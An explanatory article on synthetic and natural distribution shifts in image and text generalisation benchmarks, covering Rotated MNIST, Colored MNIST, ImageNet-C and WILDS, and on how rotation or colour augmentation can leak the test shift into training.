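# Synthetic and natural distribution shifts in generalisation benchmarks, and when prior knowledge leaks the test

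## What makes a distribution shift synthetic or natural?

In machine learning, a distribution shift is a difference between the distribution that a model's training data come from and the one that its test data come from. A distribution determines how often each kind of input appears and which labels go with it. Standard evaluation has no shift, because a researcher splits one set of labelled examples at random, trains a model on one part and tests it on the other. Outside the laboratory, the two distributions usually differ. For example, a hospital may run a tumour detector on its own tissue slides when the detector was trained on slides from three other hospitals, which stain tissue slightly differently. Generalisation benchmarks deliberately reproduce this situation by scoring a model on test data from a different distribution than its training data.

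Benchmark designers obtain a difference between training and test data in two ways. Some apply a specified transformation or construction rule to existing data, for instance by rotating pictures of digits, which produces a synthetic shift. Others leave the data unmodified and rely on how it was collected, for instance by testing on slides from a hospital that isn't in the training set. This is a natural shift, and nobody has an exact formula for it. Researchers define the two categories differently, so the classification of several well-known datasets depends on the definition used.

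### Domains, training and what the developer may see

A domain is a group of data that share the same conditions, such as the hospital, camera or rotation angle. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, represents each domain d by its own distribution P(x, y | d) over inputs x and labels y. The training distribution is a mixture of these, Σ q(d) · P(x, y | d), where q(d) is the share of domain d. The test distribution mixes the same domains with different shares. If a hospital has a share of zero in training and one in testing, all the test data come from a hospital that was absent from the training data.

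Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), ignores domains. It pools all the training examples and looks for the predictor f with the lowest average error, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x), y), where n is the number of examples and ℓ measures the error on one of them. For the tumour detector, this means pooling the slides from all three hospitals. ERM will readily use a spurious feature, which is one that predicts the label in the training data but not across domains in general. If one species of deer often walks past a particular fence, the fence predicts the deer only at that camera.

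A model is invariant to a transformation if its prediction stays the same when the input is transformed. A rotation-invariant digit classifier labels a 4 as a 4 whether it is upright or tilted by 30 degrees. Developers commonly achieve invariance through data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the training examples, usually with the labels unchanged. For example, they might add a mirrored photograph of a cat to the training set, still labelled as a cat.

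Benchmarks also differ in which data the developer may use. In domain generalisation, the developer trains on several domains and tries to predict well on a test domain without any data from it. In domain adaptation, the developer may also train on unlabelled data from the test domain. For the tumour task, an adaptation method would get the new hospital's slides without the pathologists' annotations, while a generalisation method would get nothing from that hospital. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced the DomainBed software for comparing domain generalisation methods, points out that without test-domain data a method has to assume that something stays the same across training and test domains. Domain generalisation restricts only the data, so a developer who has never seen a test image can still know that the test digits will be rotated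 by 45 degrees.

### Seven benchmarks

Three of the most important benchmarks here consist of altered versions of existing images. Rotated MNIST contains handwritten digits from MNIST rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees, with each angle as a domain. A model trains on five of the angles and is tested on the sixth.

Colored MNIST gives each digit a colour that correlates with the label, and the correlation varies by domain. In DomainBed's version, the correlations are +90%, +80% and −90%. Colour is a spurious feature by construction, since a rule that predicts the label from colour works in the first two domains but fails in the third, where the correlation is reversed.

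In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images in 1,000 classes. A corruption is a low-level change to an image at test time. The 15 corruptions cover noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression.

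The other four consist of images that nobody altered to create the shift. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made ImageNetV2 by repeating ImageNet's original collection process. They drew 10,000 new images from the same site, Flickr, chose ones uploaded in a similar period and gave crowd workers the original labelling instructions.

ObjectNet is a test set of object photographs that shares 113 classes with ImageNet. The photographers varied the objects' rotation and background, and used a few viewpoints that the designers had chosen beforehand.

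The WILDS version of Camelyon17 consists of small patches of lymph-node tissue from five Dutch hospitals, and the model predicts whether a patch contains tumour. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth the validation data, and a fifth the test data.

iWildCam, also from WILDS, has 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, which are fixed wildlife cameras that heat or motion sets off. The model names the species, or reports an empty frame, and the cameras in the test set are not those in the training set.

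### Two definitions

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift natural if the dataset relies only on unmodified images, and synthetic if someone modified existing images specifically to test robustness. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, make much the same distinction between modelled image transformations and changes that arise in real applications. A shaky hand and a motion-blur filter can produce very similar pictures, but on this view the blur from the hand is natural and the blur from the filter is synthetic.

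Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz count Rotated MNIST and Colored MNIST as synthetic because "we know what features will generalize a priori". In Rotated MNIST, for example, one can tell before training that the shape of the strokes will carry over to a new angle but their tilt will not. In their view, the domains in DomainBed's other five datasets arise from natural processes, so a developer may sensibly use prior knowledge there, but must not add rotated copies to the training data of Rotated MNIST.

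The two definitions agree on the easy cases. Under both, Rotated MNIST and Colored MNIST are synthetic and iWildCam is natural. ImageNet-C is not part of DomainBed, but it would presumably count as synthetic there too, since its designers wrote the code for every corruption and the object stays in the image.

The two criteria conflict when someone knows the shift but nobody has edited the images. Suppose a hospital buys a scanner that, according to its manual, tints every slide blue by a fixed amount. The slides are unmodified, so the shift is natural under Taori and colleagues' wording. But a developer with the manual knows exactly which features will survive the shift, so it looks synthetic under the DomainBed criterion.

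The DomainBed criterion is the more relevant of the two to whether prior knowledge can spoil a test, because knowing what will generalise spoils the test and editing the images does not. It is also much harder to apply, because this knowledge can be partial and varies from person to person, whereas an image has either been edited or not.

### Cases in between

PACS is hard to classify because its images are natural but its shift is closer to a designed one. Its domains are art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same classes of object. The pictures are real and unmodified, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz place it among the natural datasets. But somebody chose those four styles, and their names alone are enough to predict a good deal about the shift. A sketch has little colour or texture, so a model will have to rely on the outline. Koh and colleagues class PACS among shifts that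 come from combining disparate datasets, and note that many of these are more drastic than anything likely to arise in deployment.

Similarly, Taori and colleagues list ObjectNet as natural, but Koh and colleagues put it under "constrained splits", their heading for benchmarks with realistic data whose shift would not necessarily occur in the wild. They put it there because its pre-specified viewpoints differ from the angles at which people normally take pictures. Anyone who has read how the photographers worked knows that the shift is in viewpoint and background.

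Even the shift in Camelyon17 is partly designed. Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive, and they cite earlier work on similar datasets that points to staining as the main source of variation between hospitals. In iWildCam, they assigned cameras to training and test at random. Both shifts are natural under either definition, but a developer starts work on Camelyon17 with a fairly specific idea of what will differ.

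ImageNet-A is also odd because a precise rule produced the test set without altering any photographs. It contains labelled photographs from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites that a ResNet-50 (a widely used image classifier) misclassified. Taori and colleagues treat it as a natural shift, though under a separate heading for adversarially filtered data. Because the rule refers only to a model's mistakes, a developer who knows it still doesn't know which visual features make the photographs hard, and so cannot turn it into an augmentation as they could with a rule such as "the digits are rotated".

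Test images from generative models reverse that situation. Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, generate both the training and the test images with the same model, which turns a latent code (a long list of random numbers) into a realistic small picture. They draw the training codes from one region of the latent space and the test codes from another, and they define the intensity of the shift as

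I = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |B|,

where A is the region that the training distribution covers and B the region that the test distribution covers. With identical regions the intensity is zero, and it rises towards one as the overlap shrinks. In one version they rotate half of a hypersphere by a chosen angle, so they can set the severity as finely as they like.

Taori and colleagues' definition does not settle this case, because the images are neither modified versions of existing images nor photographs. The DomainBed criterion does not settle it clearly either. The designers know where the test codes lie in the latent space, but they cannot tell from this what has changed in the picture, and the shifted images do not look drastically different. It seems best to call the shift synthetic because a construction rule produces it, although its designers know far less about it than the designers of Rotated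 MNIST know about theirs.

### Shifts in text

Research on language uses finer categories. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) proposed the GenBench taxonomy of generalisation tests, and its journal version appeared as *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (2023). One of the taxonomy's five axes is the source of the shift, which determines how much control the experimenter has and therefore what conclusions an experiment can support.

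The formal version starts from a base distribution over inputs, labels and a property τ, such as sentence length. A partitioning rule then uses τ to assign examples to the training or test set. The four sources differ in how much of this process the experimenter controls.

| Source of the shift | What the experimenter controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Naturally occurring | Neither the texts nor the partitioning rule | Training on texts from one period, testing on texts from another |
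| Partitioned natural corpus | The partitioning rule only | A translation corpus with the longer sentences placed in the test set |
| Generated shift | The content of one side, usually the test set | HANS, a set of sentences built to defeat shortcuts that models pick up from natural text |
| Fully generated | Both the texts and the partitioning rule | SCAN, a set of artificial commands |

The second row describes a kind of test that is hard to classify as simply synthetic or natural. When a researcher holds back the long sentences for testing, every sentence is authentic, so the shift is natural if the criterion is whether the data was modified. But the researcher also knows exactly how training and test data differ, and could prepare a model for that difference. ImageNet-A arguably belongs in this row too, because Hupkes and colleagues allow τ to be a property relative to a model, and "a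 ResNet-50 got it wrong" is such a property.

### What each kind offers

Synthetic shifts take little work to create. Laugros and colleagues observe that a researcher can corrupt images that already have labels, whereas a natural benchmark requires finding data that existing datasets do not cover and then labelling it. For Camelyon17, pathologists marked tumour regions by hand.

Synthetic shifts also let researchers control the cause of a failure. If a classifier recognises a photograph and then fails on the same photograph with fog added, the fog is responsible, and the researcher can vary its density to see where the failure begins. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as E[P(f(c(x)) = y)], the probability that a classifier f labels a corrupted image c(x) correctly, averaged over corruptions c drawn from a set C. They intend the weights on C to approximate how often such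 corruptions occur in the real world, and they chose effects with everyday counterparts, such as the noise in a photograph taken in low light. The measure is only as realistic as that approximation. The set leaves out much of what changes between two real collections of photographs, such as which objects appear and what surrounds them.

Natural shifts include those changes without anyone having to think of them. Between two camera traps, the illumination, colour, camera angle, background, vegetation and relative frequency of the animals can all change together, as they would for an ecologist who sets up a new camera. However, a drop in accuracy does not by itself show which change caused it. Friedman and Chowers say existing datasets force a choice between controllability and realism, and natural benchmarks give up controllability.

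The uncertainty extends even to ImageNetV2, a test set that Recht and colleagues tried to build without a distribution shift. They split the difference between a model's error on the old test set and its error on the new one into three parts. An adaptivity gap arises if researchers have tuned their models to the old test images, a distribution gap arises if the two sets differ systematically, and a generalisation gap arises from chance in sampling the new images. Statistics can bound the generalisation gap, but it is unclear how to separate the other two for any single model. Recht and colleagues concede that they lack a precise definition of either distribution, including the one from which they drew the new images.

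## Why does adding rotations make Rotated MNIST uninformative?

The test digits in Rotated MNIST are known to differ from the training digits in their angle, whereas nobody can say exactly how ImageNetV2 differs from ImageNet. A developer can therefore produce the supposedly unseen Rotated MNIST test data in advance by rotating the training digits. A classifier trained on these rotated digits may read tilted digits very well, but its score no longer shows that it can read digits at an angle missing from its training data.

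### The benchmark and the rule against rotating

Ghifary, Kleijn and colleagues (2015) introduced this version of the dataset in *Domain Generalization for Object Recognition with Multi-task Autoencoders*. They took 1,000 random digits from MNIST, 100 per class, shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels and called them the 0-degree domain. They then rotated the same digits counterclockwise in steps of 15 degrees, up to 75, to make five more domains. The angle left out of training represented an unseen view of an object.

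DomainBed keeps the six angles but divides all 70,000 MNIST digits among them, partly because its designers, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, regard reusing the same digits in training and testing as a leak. In the first version of their paper, from July 2020, they also write that on the two MNIST datasets "using too much prior knowledge (e.g. by augmenting with rotations) is off-limits". Their reason is that people know in advance which features will generalise, which is also why they consider these datasets synthetic.

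The sentence appears in the 2020 version but not in the one that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published in 2021 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. There they say only that the MNIST datasets are synthetic because the changes across domains "are well understood", and they no longer explicitly forbid anything. The MNIST scores in both versions comply with the 2020 rule, because they use no augmentation on those datasets. On the other five, they use random crops, flips, colour changes and occasional conversion to grey.

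### How the test data get into the training data

Let P be the distribution of the test domain, for instance upright digits with their labels, and let Q be the distribution of the training data after augmentation. Suppose that a share w of Q consists of examples distributed exactly like the test examples:

Q = w · P + (1 − w) · R,

where R is the distribution of everything else in the augmented data. The error of a classifier f on Q is then a weighted average of its errors on the two parts:

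err_Q(f) = w · err_P(f) + (1 − w) · err_R(f).

The last term cannot be negative, so dropping it gives

err_P(f) ≤ err_Q(f) / w.

Any classifier with a low enough error on the augmented training distribution must also have a low error on the test domain, even if it cannot handle new angles.

For example, suppose the benchmark holds out 0 degrees, so the training digits are at 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees. The developer rotates each image by an angle chosen at random from the eleven multiples of 15 between −75 and 75 degrees. Exactly one of these rotations makes a given digit upright, such as −15 degrees for a digit at 15 degrees. One augmented digit in eleven is therefore upright, and w = 1/11. If the classifier gets 0.5% of the augmented digits wrong, it gets at most 11 × 0.5% = 5.5% of the upright ones wrong, without having to extrapolate to a new angle.

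The 5.5% figure is a worst case in which every error falls on an upright digit. If the errors were spread evenly over the angles, the test error would also be 0.5%. The developer does not need to know which angle the benchmark holds out, since the same eleven steps produce each of the six angles with probability 1/11. A developer who did know could rotate every training digit to that angle, so that w would be 1 and the augmented training distribution would be the test distribution.

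In the derivation, err_Q is the error over the whole augmented distribution. The error on a finite set of training images can be much lower, because a network can memorise them. The derivation also requires every domain to contain the same mix of digits and handwriting. If sevens were half as common in the training domains as in the test domain, w would fall to 1/22.

The derivation also assumes that rotation changes only a digit's orientation. But software has to estimate new pixel values when it rotates an image by 15 degrees, so a digit rotated by 15 degrees and back is slightly blurrier than the original. A classifier could in principle treat the two differently. This matters most when the held-out angle is 0 degrees, because those test digits are unrotated.

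### What happens when someone tries it

Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, added rotations to a variant of Rotated MNIST with four angles. Each domain had a random number of training examples of each digit, between 80 and 160, so the mix of digits differed between domains. They trained a small convolutional network on three of the angles and tested it on 10,000 other digits turned to the fourth. They compared plain ERM with ERM on digits rotated by a random angle between 0 and 359 degrees. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs.

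| Held-out angle | Plain ERM | ERM with random rotations |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 75.4% | 96.1% |
| 30° | 93.4% | 95.9% |
| 60° | 94.5% | 95.7% |
| 90° | 79.6% | 95.9% |
| Average | 85.7% | 95.9% |

With random rotations, accuracy hardly depends on which angle is missing, as expected if the network has in effect trained on all of them. Two methods designed for generalising to new domains averaged 87.4% and 88.3% in the same experiment. Ranked by these averages, random rotation would appear to be by far the best method for generalising to unseen angles, even though it supplies the missing angle during training.

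The bound above only partly explains this result. If the random angles are whole degrees, only one digit in 360 lands on any particular angle, so the bound multiplies the augmented error by 360 and is too loose to be useful. The network must also treat a digit at 29 or 31 degrees much like one at 30, but this generalisation is very mild compared with the 30-degree jump the benchmark was supposed to test.

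The gain also depends on knowing that the domains differ by rotation and choosing the augmentation to match. When Ilse and colleagues applied every augmentation on their list at once, including rotation, shearing, flips and colour changes, average accuracy fell to 70.5%, well below plain ERM. They suggest that some combinations destroy the features that identify the digit.

The training data may already reveal that the domains differ by rotation, since the training domains are visibly tilted by different amounts. Ilse and colleagues have some evidence for this. They trained a second classifier to predict which domain an image came from, tried each augmentation in turn, and kept the one that lowered the classifier's accuracy most. Using only the training domains, this procedure picked rotation every time. But someone had already included rotation among the candidates, and Ilse and colleagues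 acknowledge that choosing the candidates takes prior knowledge.

### How much room is left without augmentation

Even when developers follow the rule, Rotated MNIST is no longer a demanding test. In the 2021 version of the DomainBed paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report these accuracies for plain ERM:

| Held-out angle | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
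| Accuracy | 95.9% | 98.9% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 96.4% | 98.0% |

The two end angles are the hardest because they require extrapolation. With 0 degrees held out, all the training angles lie on one side, the nearest at 15 degrees. With 30 degrees held out, the training set includes digits at 15 and 45 degrees, so the network only needs to interpolate. The error is about 1.1% on the four middle angles, against 4.1% and 3.6% at the ends.

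Even the domains at the ends of the rotation range overlap somewhat with the training data. Ghifary and colleagues note that the 0-degree domain is not perfectly upright, since the original digits vary in appearance. A digit written with a 15-degree clockwise slant stands upright in the 15-degree domain, so a network's training data includes some upright digits even when the 0-degree domain is held out.

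This leaves very little for a better method to gain. If accuracy at the end angles matched accuracy at the middle ones, the average would rise from 98.0% to 98.9%. The fourteen algorithms in DomainBed all score between 97.6% and 98.2%. *Contrastive ACE* (2021), which introduced a method for learning features that cause the label, reports an average of 98.5%, or 98.9% with a simple normalisation of the images. The 0.4 points gained from this preprocessing step are most of the 0.6 points that separate DomainBed's best and worst algorithms.

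A developer who added rotations might close most of the gap at the end angles and gain up to 0.9 points, which is more than the difference between the best and worst of those algorithms. When scores are this close to the maximum, a little prior knowledge about the test can easily outweigh any real difference between methods.

The original experiments left more room for improvement. Ghifary and colleagues' best method averaged 87.6%, with 82.5% at 0 degrees and 80.5% at 75 degrees. It scored only 78.6% at 45 degrees, which doesn't fit the interpolation explanation, because it had trained on angles on both sides. DomainBed's results don't show this dip, so it may have been a quirk of the smaller original dataset.

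Researchers can also make the task harder again by using less data or spacing the angles further apart. *Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition* (2020) used 2,000 digits and found that ERM without flips or crops scored 97.7% on angles from the training set but 89.0% on new ones. *Foresee What You Will Learn* (2023) tested nine angles spaced 10, 15, 20 or 30 degrees apart, and every method got worse as the spacing grew. These versions leave more room for a better method to raise the score, but a developer can make them uninformative just as easily by adding rotations to the training data.

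### An older benchmark with the same name

Larochelle and colleagues made an earlier dataset, also called rotated MNIST, in 2007. Its training and test digits come from the same distribution, so it does not test generalisation under distribution shift. *Attentive Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2020) describes it as 62,000 digits, each rotated by a random angle from the full circle, with 10,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 50,000 for testing. The task is hard because the 10,000 training examples have to cover every digit at every angle.

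Rotation augmentation is acceptable here because the training digits are already at random angles. Turning them by another random angle leaves the training distribution unchanged, so in the notation of the bound, w is 1 both before and after augmentation. The developer gets more examples of a kind the training set already contains, and the score still measures how well a model learns from a limited number of rotated digits, as intended.

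The two datasets share a name, so their scores are easy to confuse. The best-known result on the older one is an accuracy of 97.7% (2.28% error), close to ERM's 98.0% in DomainBed. But the first model trained on digits at all angles, while the ERM model never trained on the angle it was tested on.

### Building the symmetry into the network

The 2.28% comes from Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, who built knowledge of rotation into the network itself. A layer Φ is equivariant to a transformation g if

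Φ(T_g x) = T′_g Φ(x),

where T_g transforms the input x and T′_g transforms the features in a corresponding way. Invariance is the special case in which T′_g changes nothing. An ordinary convolutional layer is equivariant to shifts, because it applies the same small filter at every position in the image. If the digit moves to the right, the filter's responses move to the right with it.

Cohen and Welling extended this to quarter turns by applying each filter in four orientations, 90 degrees apart, with the same weights. Rotating the input by a quarter turn rotates the responses and moves each one to the slot for the next orientation. If a later layer keeps only the strongest response over all four orientations and all positions, its output stays the same. A filter that has learned to detect the loop of an upright 6 will then detect the loop of a 6 lying on its side, even if the training set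 contains no sideways 6.

On the older benchmark, this reduced the error to 2.28%, from 5.03% for an ordinary convolutional network. *Rotation Equivariance and Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reached 2.00% by adding a Fourier transform, and *Rotation equivariant vector field networks* (2016) reached 1.01% by also augmenting the images at test time. All these methods exploit a symmetry that the training data already have.

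In the domain generalisation version of Rotated MNIST, where rotation augmentation is forbidden, a developer can build rotation invariance into the classifier instead. A classifier that gives the same answer to an image and its rotated copy has the same error on the rotated domain as on the original one. *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025), for instance, used a network that is exactly equivariant to 45-degree rotations and approximately equivariant to others.

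The six angles in Rotated MNIST form three pairs that are 45 degrees apart: 0 and 45, 15 and 60, and 30 and 75. Whichever angle the benchmark holds out, the other angle in its pair is in the training data. A network whose output is invariant to 45-degree turns would therefore have the same error on both angles, apart from resampling effects. Cohen and Welling's quarter turns would not help in this direct way, because no two of the six angles are 90 degrees apart.

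*Using and Abusing Equivariance* (2023) describes an experiment in which the architecture was the only source of knowledge about rotation. Networks trained on unrotated MNIST were tested on digits at random angles. All the networks with layers designed for quarter turns beat the ordinary convolutional network. The exactly equivariant networks did clearly better than the approximately equivariant ones, whose results also varied much more from run to run.

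A rule that banned rotated training images but allowed any architecture would therefore be easy to get around. DomainBed's 2020 wording is probably broad enough to cover both augmentation and architecture, since it bans "too much prior knowledge" and mentions rotation augmentation only as an example. Still, some prior knowledge is unavoidable. The ordinary convolutional network that DomainBed uses for its MNIST datasets encodes the assumption that a digit stays the same digit when its position changes. This does not spoil the test, because the domains differ in angle, not position.

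### Sixes and nines

A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so large rotations can change the correct label. A classifier that is invariant to every rotation must give a 6 and an upside-down 6 the same label, so it can tell sixes from nines only by other details, such as the straight tail that many people give a 9. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask whether any features identify a digit and are truly invariant to rotation. This problem affects the older benchmark, which rotates digits through the full circle, but hardly arises in the domain generalisation version, which rotates them by at most 75 degrees.

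However, augmentation can make some sixes and nines indistinguishable. The eleven rotations in the worked example can turn a digit already at 75 degrees by another 75, to 150 degrees. A 6 at 150 degrees looks like a 9 at −30 degrees, which the augmented data also contain. If every 9 were an exact upside-down 6, and each digit made up a tenth of the data, even the best possible classifier would get about 1.5% of the augmented examples wrong, so the example's 0.5% error rate would be impossible. Real sixes and nines are not exact upside-down copies of each other, so the unavoidable error is presumably smaller.

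A developer who knows that the test digits are upright can turn digits back only, by 0 to 75 degrees, so that no 6 comes to look like any 9 in the data. The share w also rises to 1/6, so an augmented error of 0.5% guarantees a test error of at most 3%. Knowing the range of the test angles therefore helps more than just knowing that the digits are rotated. Ilse and colleagues rotated digits through the full circle. Confusion between sixes and nines may be one reason their accuracy stayed near 96%, though the small training sets could also explain it.

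### The same problem with colour

Colored MNIST has a similar weakness, although the kind of shift is different. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) introduced the dataset to test whether the training method of the same name (IRM) could ignore a misleading colour. IRM is designed to learn features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain.

The designers give the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 another, then flip each label with a probability of 25%. They colour each digit red or green according to the resulting label, but use the wrong colour with a probability that depends on the domain. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) gives this probability as 20% in one training domain, 10% in the other and 90% in the test domain.

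Colour therefore agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the training domains, but only 10% of the time in the test domain. DomainBed names the domains +80%, +90% and −90% after these rates. The shape of the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain. Because of the label noise, colour predicts the label better than shape does in training, so ERM relies on colour. Without the noise, shape would predict the label almost perfectly, and ERM would gain little from using anything else. In the experiments of Ilse and colleagues, ERM scored 87.4% on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain.

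A developer who knows that colour is the problem can remove it by converting the images to greyscale. The domains differ only in how colour relates to the label, so in greyscale they all have the same distribution. The task is then ordinary digit recognition with noisy labels. Because the noise is random, a model that uses only shape cannot be expected to exceed 75% accuracy, however well it recognises the digits.

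Arjovsky and colleagues trained this greyscale model with plain ERM, and it scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in testing, close to the best achievable accuracy. *Invariant Risk Minimization* calls it an "oracle" because it is built to ignore colour, which the other methods are supposed to learn to do. (This is different from oracle selection, which means choosing hyperparameters on test data.) IRM, the method for which the benchmark was designed, scored lower, reaching 66.9% in the comparison by Ilse and colleagues with hyperparameters tuned on the test domain.

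Augmentation works about as well as converting the images to greyscale. Ilse and colleagues randomised the hue and position of the digits during training and reached 74.1% accuracy on the test domain. If a developer recolours every training digit red or green at random, half the digits have the wrong colour for their label, compared with 90% in the test domain. The earlier bound then gives w = 0.5/0.9 = 5/9, so more than half of the augmented training data is, in effect, test data.

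The 75% ceiling applies only to models that ignore colour. Someone who knew that the correlation reverses could predict the opposite of what the colour suggests and score 90% in the test domain. Scores above 75% also occur in DomainBed, which tests on each of the three domains in turn. The algorithm adaptive risk minimisation scored 82.0% on the +90% domain, which suggests that it was using colour there. A higher score on Colored MNIST therefore does not always indicate greater invariance.

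Unlike Rotated MNIST, Colored MNIST leaves plenty of room for improvement, since ERM scores only 10.0% in DomainBed when the domain with the reversed colours is held out. But a developer with the right prior knowledge can get close to 75% in one step. Even DomainBed's usual augmentations for photographs, which include random colour changes and turning 10% of the images grey, would partly solve Colored MNIST if they were switched on for it.

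Researchers still use both constructions. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) combines them in Rotated-Colored MNIST, where each domain has its own angle and its own rate of misleading colours, and uses the dataset only as a diagnostic. Because the designers control both factors, they can check whether a method keeps relying on digit shape as the training domains become more varied. Knowing the exact shift helps with this check, as long as nobody builds that knowledge into the method under test.

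## Is it enough to ban the exact test corruptions from training?

A developer who rotates the training digits of Rotated MNIST trains on the test transformation itself. The same can happen with ImageNet-C, because anyone can download the code for its 15 corruptions and apply them to the training images. Its designers therefore asked researchers not to do this. But a developer can obey the rule and still use other operations to make training images that closely resemble the corrupted test images. Training on such images seems to account for a good part of the progress on ImageNet-C.

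### The rule and the case for it

The standard score on ImageNet-C compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet, an older image classifier. For a corruption c,

CE_c = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c),

where E(s, c) is the model's error rate at severity s and both sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE_c over the 15 corruptions. Dividing by AlexNet's errors prevents a destructive corruption such as fog from outweighing a mild one such as brightness. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

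Hendrycks and Dietterich write that networks "should not be trained on" the test corruptions, because researchers who did so would overestimate a model's robustness. Elsewhere in the paper, they only discourage the practice and ask researchers to disclose it. They explicitly allow training on other distortions, such as uniform noise. For tuning, they provide four extra corruptions, one per category: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturate (colours made stronger or weaker).

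At the time, there was good reason to think that a ban on the exact corruptions would suffice, because networks seemed to learn only the distortions they trained on. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks on distorted photographs from 16 everyday categories, where guessing gives 6.25% accuracy. Each network beat human observers on the distortion it had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, and vice versa. Networks trained on eight distortions did well on all eight but scored only 11 to 14% on a type of noise left out of training, compared with over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

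Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, applied the rule with some care. Their method applies three random chains of simple operations, such as rotation, to copies of a training image. It overlays the results with random weights, then blends this mixture with the original image. A further term in the training objective rewards similar predictions on the original and on two such mixtures.

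They took the operations from AutoAugment, an earlier augmentation method, but left out contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out a patch of the image) because these might overlap with ImageNet-C. They also used no noise or blur, and they removed the same operations from AutoAugment when comparing it with their own method. Another competitor, Patch Gaussian, adds Gaussian noise to part of an image. Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, so they replaced it with uniform noise.

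AugMix reduced the mean corruption error of a ResNet-50 from 80.6% to 68.4%. Although the network never trained on a blurring operation, its corruption error on motion blur fell from 84% to 66%, a larger drop than on any corruption except contrast.

### How shifted copies imitate blur

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) offer an explanation for results like this in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each network, they picked one basic operation, applied it to a training image at several random strengths and overlaid the results, much as AugMix does. They then tested all the networks on motion blur.

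None of the networks had trained on motion blur, but those trained with geometric operations handled it much better than a network trained on clean images. Those trained with colour operations did no better than the clean-image network. Geometric operations help because several copies of a photograph, each shifted sideways by a different amount and overlaid, look like a photograph from a moving camera. A ban on motion blur would still allow sideways shifts, which produce much the same training images when overlaid.

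### A distance between augmentations and corruptions

To test this idea beyond one example, Mintun and colleagues needed a measure of how similar two transformations are. They took a network trained without any of the augmentations under study and used its last hidden layer as a list of features f̂(x) for each image x. They described a transformation t by its average effect on those features,

f(t) = E[f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x)],

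where the average runs over a fixed sample of images. Two transformations are similar if their feature vectors f(t) lie close together, whether or not the code behind them has anything in common.

An augmentation scheme produces many different transformations, so the comparison has to be between distributions. The obvious choice is the distance between the two averages:

d_mean = ‖E[f(a)] − E[f(c)]‖,

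where a is a random transformation from the augmentation scheme and c a random instance of the corruption. This turns out to be a poor predictor of error. Suppose that a share w of the augmented images has impulse noise (scattered bright or dark pixels) and the rest have motion blur, and that the test uses impulse noise. The average for the augmentation is then w · μ_noise + (1 − w) · μ_blur, and its distance from μ_noise is

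(1 − w) · ‖μ_blur − μ_noise‖.

With w at 10%, this distance is still 90% of what it would be without any noise in training, so one would expect the network to do badly. But in Mintun and colleagues' experiment, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy training images fell almost to zero. They attribute this to networks being good at memorising rare examples. The bound for rotated digits similarly required only one augmented digit in eleven to match the test.

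They therefore proposed the minimal sample distance, which ignores everything in the augmentation scheme except its closest match to the corruption:

d_MSD = min ‖f(a) − E[f(c)]‖,

where the minimum runs over a finite random sample of transformations from the scheme. In their main experiments the sample contains 100,000 transformations. If a tenth of these added impulse noise, about 10,000 samples would lie near the noise corruption, and the distance would be small. A scheme broad enough to come close to many different corruptions can have a small minimal sample distance to all of them, although its average lies close to none.

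### The 512 augmentation schemes

Mintun and colleagues took the nine basic operations from AugMix, five geometric and four affecting colour, and made an augmentation scheme from each of their 2⁹ = 512 subsets. For each scheme, they trained a network on CIFAR-10, measured its error on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C (the small-image version of ImageNet-C), and calculated the minimal sample distance from the scheme to each corruption.

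Mintun and colleagues compared distance and error by Spearman rank correlation, which equals 1 when ranking the schemes by distance gives the same order as ranking them by error. The correlation exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. It was highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86), and weak for brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35). They suggest that the correlation is weak for brightness because brightness is a single low-level property that already varies a lot between photographs, so the features may not represent it well. Features from a different network architecture gave much the same pattern.

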